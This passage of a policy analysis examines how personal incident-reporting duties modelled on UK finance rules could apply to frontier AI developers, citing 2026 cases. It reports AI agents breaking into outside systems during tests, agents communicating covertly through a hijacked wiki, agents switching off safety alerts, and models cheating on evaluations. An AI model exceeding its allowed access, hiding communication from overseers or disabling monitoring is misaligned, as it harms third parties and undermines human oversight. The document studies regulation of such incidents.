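- near misses that only luck or somebody outside the company prevented from becoming serious; and
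- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

The bill would apply only to models that the Secretary had designated. If it had covered OpenAI's models, the company might have had to report before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that the agents were misusing an internal service. If that amounted to a reasonable belief that a model was seeking unauthorised access, the report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the break-in. If the evidence was not strong enough until 5 July, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.

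The evaluators wanted to see whether models could hack a target inside the test, not whether they would hack OpenAI. This weakens the argument OpenAI could have made under an exclusion for behaviour that appears "solely" because evaluators set out to provoke it.

The Moran bill would have required an earlier report than SC4, partly because it puts the duty on the developer, which can be treated as knowing what its on-call staff know. A law could combine the bill's list with a personal duty by requiring staff to report every listed event to a named manager within a day or two.

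### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these breaches either.

If companies had a duty to report what they know, the important date would be when Anthropic's staff realised what had happened. They stayed silent for three months if they knew in April, but disclosed the breaches within nine days if they discovered them by checking old tests after OpenAI's announcement. A regulator would need the internal records to tell which, so the law should require reports to include the date of discovery, as the Moran bill does.

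Google's case raises the same question over a longer period, because in September it confirmed intrusions that had happened during a test in May. If managers knew from the start, SC4 would probably have applied well before September. SB 53 would have required a report only if the intrusions had hurt somebody or met the strict test for deception.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. A European Commission spokesperson later said that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied.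 The filing at least shows that a company can report an event before lawyers settle whether it has to.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is different because there was no known victim. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

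A regulator would reasonably expect to hear that a leading developer had cancelled a major release over safety. The managers who made the decision must have known about the test results, so SC4's requirement of awareness would be met. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's definition treats such a decision as an incident. The Moran bill would probably require a report if the tests showed the model getting around safeguards or seeking unauthorised access. Its exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply if the behaviour indicates how the model would act after release, and OpenAI presumably held the model back because it feared the model would act that way.

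The table compares the likely results. It assumes that senior managers knew the main facts and that the Moran bill covered the models.

| Event | SC4-style standard | SB 53 | EU serious incident | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, from 20 July at the latest | No, according to the state | Doubtful, because the main model was unreleased | Yes, possibly before the break-in |
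| Anthropic's three breaches | Yes | No | Depends on the harm and on whether the models were on the market | Yes |
| Google's intrusions in May | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the same facts | Probably |
| German wiki | Probably | No | Uncertain, but OpenAI filed a report | Yes |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No | No | Probably |

The open standard and the Moran bill cover much the same events, so a well-drafted list need not be narrow. But the bill was written in June 2026, a year after California's SB 53, and by then developers had already seen models try to escape their controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that three of that act's four triggers require no harm, so newer federal proposals have generally moved away from California's approach.

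### An ambiguous result

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts meant to flag misbehaving models. The company said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The agents may have been trying to avoid monitoring, or may have treated the alerts as an obstacle to finishing their work. The incident affected nobody outside OpenAI.

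Under SB 53, the company would have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could hardly decide either without knowing why the agents had acted that way. The Moran bill comes closer to requiring a report because it covers behaviour "expressing" that a model is trying to undermine human control, though a developer could still argue about what the behaviour expressed. An SC4-style standard suits this case best, because a regulator would want to know that alerts had failed for unknown reasons, and the manager could report that uncertainty along with the facts.

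One practical criterion is whether a safety test result changed the company's own plans. If managers delay a release, shut down a model or add safeguards because of a result, they can't easily claim that it was immaterial. But this criterion could discourage companies from taking precautions, so a change of plans should count as only one kind of evidence that a result was material.

### A near miss

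Suppose an AI agent being tested obtains a password for a hospital's computers, but the test ends on schedule before the agent uses it. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt. The Moran bill's near-miss clause could apply, because it was luck that the test ended in time. The clause would not apply if the developer's monitoring had stopped the agent. Even then, obtaining the password might count as an attempt to gain unauthorised access.

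The Moran bill distinguishes incidents averted by luck from those stopped by safeguards, to limit the number of reports. But an attack stopped only by the last line of defence is also useful information for a regulator, as was the United Airlines crew's near miss six weeks before the TWA crash. Kolt and colleagues want developers' incident reports to include near misses, and they point out that existing databases mostly record past harm. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for hazards as well as actual incidents. Developers could report blocked attempts in a regular summary and reserve urgent reports for near misses that their safeguards failed to catch.

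### A staff warning that management rejects

Media reports suggest that somebody warned OpenAI before July that its training methods could lead to an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models were good enough to cheat their way through the systems they ran on.

A regulator would not want to hear about every such concern. Researchers at frontier developers disagree about risk all the time, and managers often have good reasons to reject a warning. In UK finance, the FCA allows senior managers to weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to follow an independent review's recommendations.

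A warning becomes more important when it comes from someone whose job is to approve the test or release, and a manager overrules them. The regulator could require a report whenever a company goes ahead against a formal safety recommendation. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that developers should report when they did not adopt internal review procedures or when those procedures did not work. Companies could avoid such a rule by no longer asking for formal recommendations, so the law would also have to require a safety review before major decisions.

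None of the listed approaches handles this case well. The Moran bill covers models' behavior and capabilities, not disagreements between employees. SC4 could cover it, but only if the regulator had made clear that it expected to hear about such decisions. Otherwise a manager could honestly believe that the argument was an internal company matter.

### A capability found inside the company

Often, only a developer's own staff can use its most capable model. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research, and they want reporting laws to focus more on internal models. The EU's exemption for testing before release covers many of these models.

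SB 53 covers risks from internal models mainly through large developers' regular summaries to the state. A developer that found in January that an internal model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen might wait until the end of March to report it. The Moran bill would give the developer seven days. SC4 would require a prompt report once a responsible manager knew, even if the developer never released the model.

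It is hard to tell when a company "discovers" a capability, though. Test scores improve gradually, and experts may disagree about when a model's help with a cyberattack becomes material. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, shows that large developers must already define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their published safety frameworks. A regulator could require a report whenever a model crosses one. Developers set these thresholds themselves and might set them too high, but an SC4-style duty would still apply to a serious capability below the threshold.

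### The cost of too many reports

An official who reads about hundreds of harmless test failures may miss a serious one. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, but some limit is necessary.

A large personal penalty makes over-reporting worse. Suppose a report costs a manager $20,000 in staff time and inconvenience, while hiding a material event carries a one-in-five chance of a $1 million penalty. The manager will report anything with more than a 10% chance of being material. If the penalty is $10 million, the threshold falls to 1%, and many of the extra reports will be about events that are almost certainly harmless.

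Banking has had a similar problem. The economist Előd Takáts argued in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf" that heavy fines for failing to report suspicious transactions lead banks to report too many, so investigators struggle to find the important ones. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023. Data protection had a milder version of the problem soon after the EU's 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches took effect in 2018. The UK's regulator was getting about 500 calls a week, and in about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to its staff that the breach did not need reporting.

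A list doesn't necessarily prevent over-reporting either. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. The Moran bill covers attempts to deceive evaluators, excluding only those that a test was designed to provoke. Read literally, it could require reports about many ordinary training runs. The bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to minimise undue burdens, and the regulations would probably have to exclude minor cheating.

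Regulators can also require less effort for reports of less serious events. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad triggers for short reports and narrower ones for detailed disclosures. Developers could combine minor incidents into anonymous periodic summaries. It also helps that the FCA takes reasonable enquiry into account under SC4, because otherwise reporting everything would be the safest choice.

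Staged reports would let a developer give early notice of a serious event before it knows all the details. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, and allows it to supply further details later. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, as HSF Kramer explains. The Moran bill would also require an initial report and then updates as the developer learned more.

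This staged approach could settle a disagreement between governments about how much a company should check before reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* quotes the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying that some want a deep analysis and others want to know immediately. OpenAI's practice in October 2026 was to notify those affected once it was "confident" it had identified an incident. Under a staged system, it would send a short notice when it had good reason to suspect an incident, and the analysis when that was ready. Some early notices would be false alarms, so the regulator would need to let companies withdraw them without penalty.

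## How the duty has been enforced against finance executives

No regulator appears to have punished an AI executive for staying silent about a danger, so the best evidence of how a duty like SC4 works comes from British finance. The table covers the six main cases. The first three involve older rules on openness, and the last three involve SC4 itself.

| Executive | What the regulator wasn't told | How long | How it found out | State of mind | Personal penalty |
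|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidjane Thiam, Prudential (2013) | A planned $35.5 billion takeover | At least two weeks | A leak to the press | Error of judgement | Public censure |
| Akira Kamiya, Mitsubishi UFJ (2018) | A New York regulator might restrict his work in US banking | 12 days | His group told it after a public announcement in New York | Below a reasonable standard | £22,700 |
| Takami Onodera, Mitsubishi UFJ (2018) | The New York case and what it might mean for Kamiya | 43 days | The same way | Below a reasonable standard, but not dishonest | £14,945 |
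| Kristo Käärmann, Wise (2024) | A penalty for not declaring tax | More than seven months | The silence ended in the month the tax authority named him | No finding of dishonesty | £350,000 |
| Jes Staley, Barclays (2025) | How close he was to Jeffrey Epstein, and for how long | Less than two months after a misleading letter | Press articles, then his former employer | Reckless | About £1.1 million and a ban |
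| Carlos Fuenmayor, BancTrust (2026, provisional) | A US investigation and suspension, and frozen bank accounts in Venezuela | Almost four years for the investigation, more than three for the accounts | He reported the US matters late, and the FCA read about the accounts in an article | Negligent | £99,600 |

### Prudential's takeover plan

In early 2010 the insurer Prudential was preparing to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG. On 12 February the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, met Prudential and asked about its plans for growth in Asia and for raising capital. Prudential did not mention AIA, fearing that telling the regulator would make a leak more likely. The FSA learned of the deal after a leak to the press on 27 February, which left it little time to examine a purchase that would have transformed one of Britain's largest insurers.

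In March 2013 the FSA fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million and publicly censured Thiam, the chief executive, without fining him. It found that he had been knowingly concerned in the company's failure to be open, but accepted that the failure was neither deliberate nor reckless.

Thiam's case is the only one of the six that concerns a company's own plans, so it is probably the closest to an AI developer's decision to release a powerful model. Developers also have reasons to fear leaks, since a rival could benefit from knowing what an unreleased model can do. The FSA didn't accept fear of leaks as a reason to keep the regulator out of a major decision.

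### An instruction from Tokyo

Kamiya chaired the London securities firm of the Japanese banking group Mitsubishi UFJ, and Onodera, a fellow director, was due to succeed him. Kamiya had been a senior executive at the group's main bank. In 2014 the New York Department of Financial Services was negotiating a settlement with that bank, which had pressed its consultants to remove evidence from a report on the bank's dealings with countries under US sanctions.

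The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) on Onodera gives an unusually detailed account of what he knew and when. On 6 October he learned that the New York regulator wanted the bank to take disciplinary action and had named ten people, including Kamiya. It was still unclear whether anyone would be disciplined. On 21 October a colleague told the PRA, in a meeting Onodera attended, that Kamiya would retire in early 2015 because of his age, and Onodera did not mention the New York regulator.

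A week later, a senior executive told Onodera that the negotiations were confidential and that a breach could harm the bank. On 14 November another executive told him that the group would phone the PRA once New York had published its decision, and that Onodera "should not move on his side".

Onodera sought advice from a British regulatory specialist, who first recommended telling the PRA as soon as possible. Onodera then arranged for the bank's American lawyers to brief the specialist. After the briefing, the specialist recommended waiting until New York published, and Onodera followed that advice.

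The PRA still found Onodera in breach from 6 October, the day he first heard that Kamiya was on the list. Onodera had thought he needed to report a risk only once the outcome was fairly likely or clear. The PRA replied that it expected early notice of possible action by an overseas regulator, whatever the likelihood or nature of the outcome.

It also rejected the group's instruction as an excuse. Onodera wasn't responsible for contacting the PRA, but he had to give the information to the colleagues who were. On 11 November he told one of them that Kamiya might retire early because of a regulatory matter in the US. The PRA thought this was too vague for the firm to act on.

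Kamiya knew less than his designated successor. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) on Kamiya finds that his superiors in Tokyo appeared to have deliberately kept information from him. The PRA dated his breach from 6 November, when he learned that he might face restrictions. He had wanted British advice on his duties but misread the American lawyers' cautious reply as a strong warning against seeking it. None of this reduced his fine, although both men received the standard 30% discount for settling early.

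New York's confidentiality rules made disclosure difficult, because a bank needs the state regulator's permission before it shares information about a possible enforcement action, even with another regulator. Mondaq points out that people can face conflicting requirements as a result. The PRA expected Onodera to consider his British duties promptly and take advice early. Neither notice records anyone asking New York for permission to tell the PRA.

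The head of an AI developer's London office could face the same problem. Suppose the developer's AI agent breaks into computers in several countries, and lawyers in California tell the London head to say nothing until an American agency has finished its inquiry. On the PRA's reasoning, the London head couldn't simply obey. An AI law could spare executives this choice between two legal duties by giving the British regulator a confidential channel to its American counterpart.

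### Taxes, a suspension and frozen accounts

Käärmann co-founded the money-transfer company Wise and is its chief executive. He sold shares worth £10 million in 2017 and didn't tell HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, about the tax he owed on them. In February 2021 he paid HMRC a penalty of £365,651. The FCA didn't hear about this until September, more than seven months later, when HMRC also put him on its public list of deliberate tax defaulters. The FCA fined him £350,000 in October 2024, after a 30% discount for settling. Wise's customers had lost nothing, but a tax penalty is clearly relevant to whether someone is fit to run a financial company.

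Fuenmayor's case is more complicated. He owns all of BancTrust, an investment bank in London, and has been its chief executive since 2018. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2026), he failed to disclose three matters:

- In December 2017 FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, told his lawyer that it was investigating him for helping to manage a US firm without the right registration.
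- In June 2019 FINRA suspended him for 15 months and fined him $20,000.
- In November 2019 Venezuela's financial intelligence unit froze his local bank accounts and those of his companies there.

BancTrust sent the FCA three applications while Fuenmayor was keeping the FINRA matter from it. On one form, the answer to a question about whether he had ever been under investigation by any regulator was no. He told the FCA he hadn't read the form carefully enough. In August 2021 other firms that dealt with BancTrust began asking about his suspension, and he reported it that December.

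BancTrust's head of compliance had also mentioned the frozen accounts in a draft of the December report. In a recorded phone call, the head of compliance told Fuenmayor that some questions on the form meant he should tell the FCA, but left the decision to him. Fuenmayor removed the mention of the accounts from the draft. He believed that the Venezuelan government was retaliating for a human rights event BancTrust had sponsored in London, and that the freeze had nothing to do with his position in Britain.

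The FCA found an article about the accounts in January 2023 during a routine search, and asked the bank whether it was accurate. In a reply that Fuenmayor helped write, the bank called the article inaccurate and didn't mention that the accounts were frozen. The bank confirmed the freeze in March, after the FCA asked about it directly.

The FCA concluded that Fuenmayor was negligent but hadn't acted without integrity, and it accepted that he was still fit to run the bank. He has challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. In its announcement of the fine, the FCA says its findings are provisional until the tribunal rules.

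### Who decides what the regulator should expect

Fuenmayor argues that SC4 covers what a regulator can reasonably expect to be told, not everything it would like to know, a distinction that matters to anyone who might copy the rule. The FCA relied partly on a statement from one of its own senior staff to show that it expected notice of the freeze. That is weak evidence of a reasonable expectation, because an official asked afterwards will rarely say that the regulator had no interest in the information.

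The FCA replies that the regulator must decide how much weight to give a fact, which it can't do if an executive withholds the fact as unimportant. Fuenmayor could have reported the freeze and explained why he thought it was political. This is persuasive in his case, since his own head of compliance had put the freeze in the draft. But if the tribunal accepted it as a general principle, managers would have to report nearly everything to be safe, even though the FCA's own guidance limits the duty to information of material significance.

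The tribunal might uphold the fine without settling this. It could find that the accounts were material under any sensible test, or that Fuenmayor should have called the FCA once he and his head of compliance disagreed. An AI law could adopt that last rule. If a developer's head of safety thinks the regulator should be told about a test result and the chief executive disagrees, the disagreement could trigger a duty to ask the regulator.

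Fuenmayor also argued that FINRA had already published his suspension in its online register. The FCA replied that it doesn't routinely search foreign registers and that it had told applicants on its form to disclose even public information. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't satisfy a duty to disclose by describing a dangerous capability on page 90 of a public report and leaving the regulator to find it.

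### The letter about Jeffrey Epstein

Staley's case is the most serious of the six and the only one that a tribunal has decided. Press articles about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, led the FCA to question Barclays in 2019, according to an earlier procedural ruling by the Upper Tribunal, *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024). Barclays replied on 8 October in a letter that Staley, then its chief executive, had approved. The bank claimed that the two men hadn't been close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined in December 2015.

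The following month JPMorgan, Staley's former employer, contacted the FCA. Hundreds of emails would later show that both claims in the letter were wrong. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) reports that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

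The tribunal found that Staley had a clear motive to play down the friendship and no reason to expect that the emails would come out when he described it to Barclays. *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), by Fountain Court Chambers, where the FCA's lead barrister practises, reports that Staley knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it. The tribunal held that he had recklessly misled the FCA.

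The FCA fined Staley £1,107,306.92 and banned him from senior management posts in regulated finance (*Final Notice*, 2025). It had wanted to fine him about £1.8 million, but the tribunal reduced the sum because Barclays had since decided not to give him deferred shares. According to press reports, he lost bonuses and share awards worth up to £17.8 million, about 16 times the fine. This supports the argument that a company can sometimes punish an executive more severely than the state can.

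SC4 probably made little difference to the result, because Staley also broke the rules on integrity and on openness with regulators, and the case began with a question from the FCA. The case would have been a stronger test of SC4 if the FCA had never asked about Epstein and Staley had said nothing. That week the FCA also banned Jean-Noel Alba and fined him £1,049,500 for breaching the rules on integrity and openness. It did not rely on SC4 in his case.

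### What the rulings and settlements establish

The cases suggest that a regulator can punish an executive for failing to disclose information without proving intent to hide it. Kamiya and Onodera fell below a reasonable standard of conduct, and the FCA called Fuenmayor negligent. Under the same approach, an AI executive who forgot to pass on a test result, or didn't realise a rule covered it, would have little protection.

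However, these precedents are weaker than they look. Thiam, Kamiya, Onodera and Käärmann all settled, so no judge had to decide whether the regulator was right. Fuenmayor's case could produce the first tribunal ruling on someone who was merely careless about SC4, since the tribunal found that Staley was reckless.

The Mitsubishi cases are also precedents only by analogy. The Bank of England's *PRA imposes financial penalty on Mr Akira Kamiya and Mr Takami Onodera* (2018) notes that the PRA didn't act under the Senior Managers Regime, which began after the events, but that SC4 now contains the same requirement to disclose.

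The PRA gave Kamiya no time to think about what he had been told. By that standard, OpenAI's delay of about 29 days over the Medicare breach looks far too long. But Kamiya had learned one simple fact about himself, whereas OpenAI was still working out what its agent had done. A regulator would have to decide how much checking was reasonable, and none of the six cases gives much guidance.

### Personal facts and hidden hazards

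Five of the six executives withheld a fact about themselves or a colleague, and in three of those cases the fact was another regulator's action. A suspension or a tax penalty has a date and usually a document to prove it. The FCA's guidance on fitness lists many such events, so a manager can look them up. An AI executive deciding whether to report an ambiguous test result has a harder judgement to make, and a regulator would have more trouble proving that judgement unreasonable.

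None of the six cases concerns a manager who knew of a dangerous flaw in the firm's own systems and kept it from the regulator. Most people want a personal duty for AI executives to cover such cases. Their absence is surprising because financial firms also have hidden hazards, such as faulty software or a model that underestimates losses.

The best-known case about a technical failure involved a different rule. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts for weeks. The FCA and PRA fined the bank a total of £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the rule that became known as SC2. The PRA found that he hadn't made sure the supplier running the system was ready, but it didn't accuse him of hiding anything.

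Regulators may prefer SC2 in a case like that because it lets them punish poor management without proving what the manager knew and when. If an AI agent escaped from a badly designed test, a regulator with both rules might focus on why the manager had allowed the test and treat the late report as secondary. SC4 would matter most when the test was well run, or when nobody outside the company had noticed the escape.

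### Who found out first

In all six cases, someone outside the firm had the information before the regulator did. Journalists had heard about Prudential's takeover, the New York regulator was negotiating over Kamiya, and the tax authority had fined Käärmann. JPMorgan had Staley's emails. FINRA had published Fuenmayor's suspension, and other firms were asking him about it.

Britain's financial regulators can hear from employees and inspect a firm's records, but they learned of these six matters mainly because of outsiders. A failed test inside an AI developer might have no outside witness.

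Fuenmayor's treatment may also discourage people from coming forward late. The FCA accepted that it probably wouldn't have discovered the FINRA investigation or suspension if he hadn't reported them. It still fined him, partly for the delay, and found no mitigating factors that justified reducing the fine. It could reasonably refuse to reward a report that came almost four years late, after other firms had started asking questions. But an executive who has already delayed for a year might conclude that staying silent is safer than reporting.

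An AI regulator could deal with this by reducing the penalty for anyone who reports the problem before an outsider discovers it. The reduction would have to shrink as the delay grew, or executives would have an incentive to wait and see whether anybody noticed.

### Less than a month's pay

Kamiya and Onodera together paid £37,645, while the two Mitsubishi companies paid £26.775 million, more than 700 times as much, for their own failures to be open. Each man's fine started at 10% of a year's income and fell to about 7% after the discount, which is less than four weeks' pay.

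The FCA fined Fuenmayor 10% of his income too, but counted everything he had earned at BancTrust over the roughly five years of the breach, a total of £996,715. His fine was therefore about half a year's pay. An advantage of this method is that the fine increases with the length of the silence. The percentage can range from zero to 40, and the FCA chose the second-lowest of five levels because he had been negligent, had made no profit from his silence and had put no customers at risk.

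Neither method would work well for an AI company founder who takes a small salary and owns shares worth billions of dollars. Fuenmayor owned all of his bank, but the FCA based his fine on his earnings there, not on the bank's value. An AI regulator that did the same could fine an executive only a few thousand dollars for hiding a danger before a launch, even if the executive gained $500 million from it.

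Executives have more to fear from losing their jobs than from any of these fines, except perhaps Staley's. Kamiya resigned two days after New York's announcement, and Staley cannot run another British bank unless the FCA lifts the ban. But Käärmann kept his job, and Fuenmayor was still chief executive when the FCA announced its decision.

Enforcement is also slow. Kamiya and Onodera were fined after four years, and almost six years passed between Staley's letter and his final penalty.

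### Two readings of a low count

MoneyAge counted only one fine from the FCA's first 34 investigations under the Senior Managers Regime, and that fine was also against Staley. In 2018 the FCA and PRA jointly fined him £642,430 over his response to a letter from a whistleblower, whom he had tried to identify. The fine did not concern volunteering information to regulators.

The FCA's annual list of fines is organised by recipient and doesn't give a separate total for the regime. In the cases described here, regulators have used SC4 against three people in the ten years since it took effect, and one of those decisions is still provisional. There may be a few other cases in which SC4 was a minor charge, but even counting those, its use would be rare given the thousands of senior managers the regime covers.

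Regulators may seldom punish managers for failing to disclose because most managers do disclose. The rule is easy to follow when the fact is personal, application forms cover most of the important events, and a manager who is unsure can call a supervisor. The surveys of senior managers fit this explanation, since nearly all respondents said the regime had improved behaviour. Supervisors can also deal with a slightly late report by complaining to the firm privately, which leaves no public record.

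The other explanation is that regulators rarely find out, or rarely act when they do. Fuenmayor's case supports this, because he kept FINRA's investigation from the FCA for almost four years while his bank was sending the FCA applications about him. If nobody had asked about his suspension, he might never have reported it. There could be several executives with similar secrets for each one exposed in a newspaper.

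A low count fits both explanations, and both are probably partly true. Regulators could learn more by reading the internal incident records of a random sample of firms and counting the serious matters that went unreported. If they found almost none, the case for deterrence would be much stronger. An AI regulator could do the same with developers' test records from its first year, when it would have only a handful of companies to check.

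## How the duty could be applied to frontier AI developers

A law for AI developers would have to create the approved posts, written responsibilities and supervision that SC4 relies on in finance, all at once. The scheme below illustrates how it might do so. It is not an existing proposal, and its deadlines and percentages are only examples.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme would cover large frontier developers as California's SB 53 defines them. Each developer would fill four posts, and a regulator would check the honesty and competence of the people in them.

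| Post | Answers for | Example of something to report |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decisions to release, and the authority and staff of the other three | A release that went ahead after the head of safety formally objected |
| Head of research | Training, and the company's own use of unreleased models | A dangerous new capability in an internal model |
| Head of safety | Tests of models, and warnings from staff | A failed test, or a worrying result that nobody can explain |
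| Head of security | Containment, monitoring and searches of old logs | A break-in by an AI agent, or the theft of a model |

The company would have to give each post to the person who runs that area, whatever their title, and report changes quickly. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August 2026 and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the scheme, Google would have had to tell the regulator who had taken over, and Hassabis would still have needed approval if he kept a say in releases.

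For many failures, it would be unclear which of two executives was responsible. The Medicare breach, for example, began in a research test, but OpenAI's security team wrote it up. SC4 lets a manager assume that the responsible colleague is dealing with a report, which suits a bank with a settled structure better than a young company that reorganises often. Because only four people would need to coordinate, the scheme could drop this assumption. Any of the four who knew of a reportable event would have to check that the company had reported it, and one report would satisfy the duty for all of them.

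The responsible manager would have to report any event on a short list, such as a break-in by an AI agent or a model switching off a safety alert. An open-ended standard like SC4 would cover serious matters that the list missed. Staff would have two days to tell the manager about a listed event, and the manager would then have 72 hours to send the regulator a first notice. The notice could be a few lines, provided it gave the date of discovery and stated what the company didn't yet know. A full account would follow within 30 days.

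The notice would also need to reach someone who could act on it. Information Age reports that OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox that Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked once a day, and that almost 36 hours passed before anybody began to assess it. Eight days later, a minister's adviser texted the agency to ask whether it had involved the Australian AI Safety Institute, which it had not. Under the scheme, notices would go through a confidential channel to a duty officer available at all hours, who could alert the country's cyber agency. The developer would still contact the victim directly, because only the victim could repair the server.

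The rule against failing to enquire would require developers to check a sample of their agents' internet activity every month, and the four managers to take reasonable steps to make sure bad news reached them. If the company discovered a serious incident, it would also have to search similar runs within 30 days or explain to the regulator why it needed longer. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is already reviewing tests dating back to November 2025, so searches on this scale are possible for a company with enough computing power.

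Penalties would start with a private warning for a report that was a few days late. The regulator could fine a careless manager or reprimand them publicly, ban a reckless one for several years, and indefinitely ban one who deliberately hid a danger. Only people who lied to the regulator or destroyed records would face prosecution. The regulator would halve the penalty for a manager who came forward before any outsider had noticed, but would reduce it by less the longer the manager had waited.

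Fines would be a percentage of total pay, including shares that vested during the breach. For an executive with a salary of $1 million and $40 million of newly vested shares, a 10% fine would be $4.1 million, compared with $100,000 if it were based on salary alone. A fine set this way would still be trivial for a founder whose billions vested years ago.

### The Medicare breach under the scheme

The table shows who at OpenAI would have been answerable on each date if Australia had had this law, and a regulator to enforce it, in June 2026.

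| Date | What happened or fell due | Who would have been answerable |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody for staying silent; the head of research for whether the test had reasonable safeguards |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | The head of security, who would have until 19 August to search similar runs |
| 12 August | The security team has its findings in writing by this date | The head of security, for making sure that the findings arrived by 14 August |
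| 17 August | Deadline for the first notice | The head of security, and any of the other three who knew |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | The same people, for a notice that was 24 days late |
| 28 September | OpenAI's statement says the model retrieved credentials | Whoever approved the earlier assurance about credentials, if they had learned it was wrong and not corrected it promptly |

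The scheme would have shortened the last four weeks of the delay much more than the first eight. OpenAI found the breach within 30 days of linking its agents to Hugging Face, so it would have met the deadline for searching. A regulator might argue that the search should have begun after the 27 June alert. But that alert was about agents taking a hacking test, and a head of security could reasonably have replied that an agent researching skin medicines was doing something different. A monthly check might not have helped either. A random 1% sample would have had a 1% chance of including the Medicare run, although software that looked for signs of hacking could have done better.

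From 14 August, the head of security could not have avoided responsibility by saying that the findings never arrived, because the job included getting them. Advice from lawyers or colleagues to wait for more facts would not have extended the deadline. Altman would have been responsible only if he knew, or if he had left the head of security without the authority or staff to report. If he did know when he reportedly met Marles in early September, he would already have been in breach for about two weeks.

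The penalty would probably have been modest, because nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant to hide the breach, and the company came forward before the victim noticed. The regulator might have reprimanded the head of security and reserved fines for a second offence. Even so, it would have known from the first day whose decision to examine, while the Australian public still did not know this when the parliamentary inquiry ended.

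### Where existing finance rules stop

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank's managers answer for the AI models the bank uses, but executives at the companies that develop those models do not. If a developer's tests showed that a model could reveal bank customers' account details, none of the developer's executives would have to tell the FCA.

The manager at the bank has to show that she took reasonable steps to control a system she can't inspect. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI. The FCA set up the Mills Review that month to examine how AI could change retail finance and how its rules might need to adapt. In October the Financial Stability Board, an international body that brings together financial regulators, published 12 practices for adopting AI. Herbert Smith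 Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit for financial institutions to manage the risks from their suppliers. All of this could lead banks to ask developers better questions, but it would not make anyone at a developer volunteer the answers.

The critical third parties regime goes further. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system. A designated company must tell the financial regulators anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to be told, a duty very close to SC4. The regulators can investigate the company, censure it and, as a last resort, stop it from supplying financial firms. The Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers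 by the end of 2026.

If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the company would owe British financial regulators a duty to volunteer information, but its executives would have no such duty personally, and the regulators would have no say over who they were. Parliament could fill this gap by bringing senior managers at designated companies into the Senior Managers Regime, which would be much quicker than creating a new system. But financial regulators know about payments and bank failures and have no particular expertise in AI models that could help someone make a pathogen. An executive could reasonably doubt that they expected to be told about such a model.

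### Regulators with the power to enforce it

American bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to place inside AI companies could investigate and publish, but couldn't stop a release. Julie Andersen Hill, the dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, drew this contrast in comments to CNBC. She thought the evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if the company chose them and could ignore their findings. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the CNBC report, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

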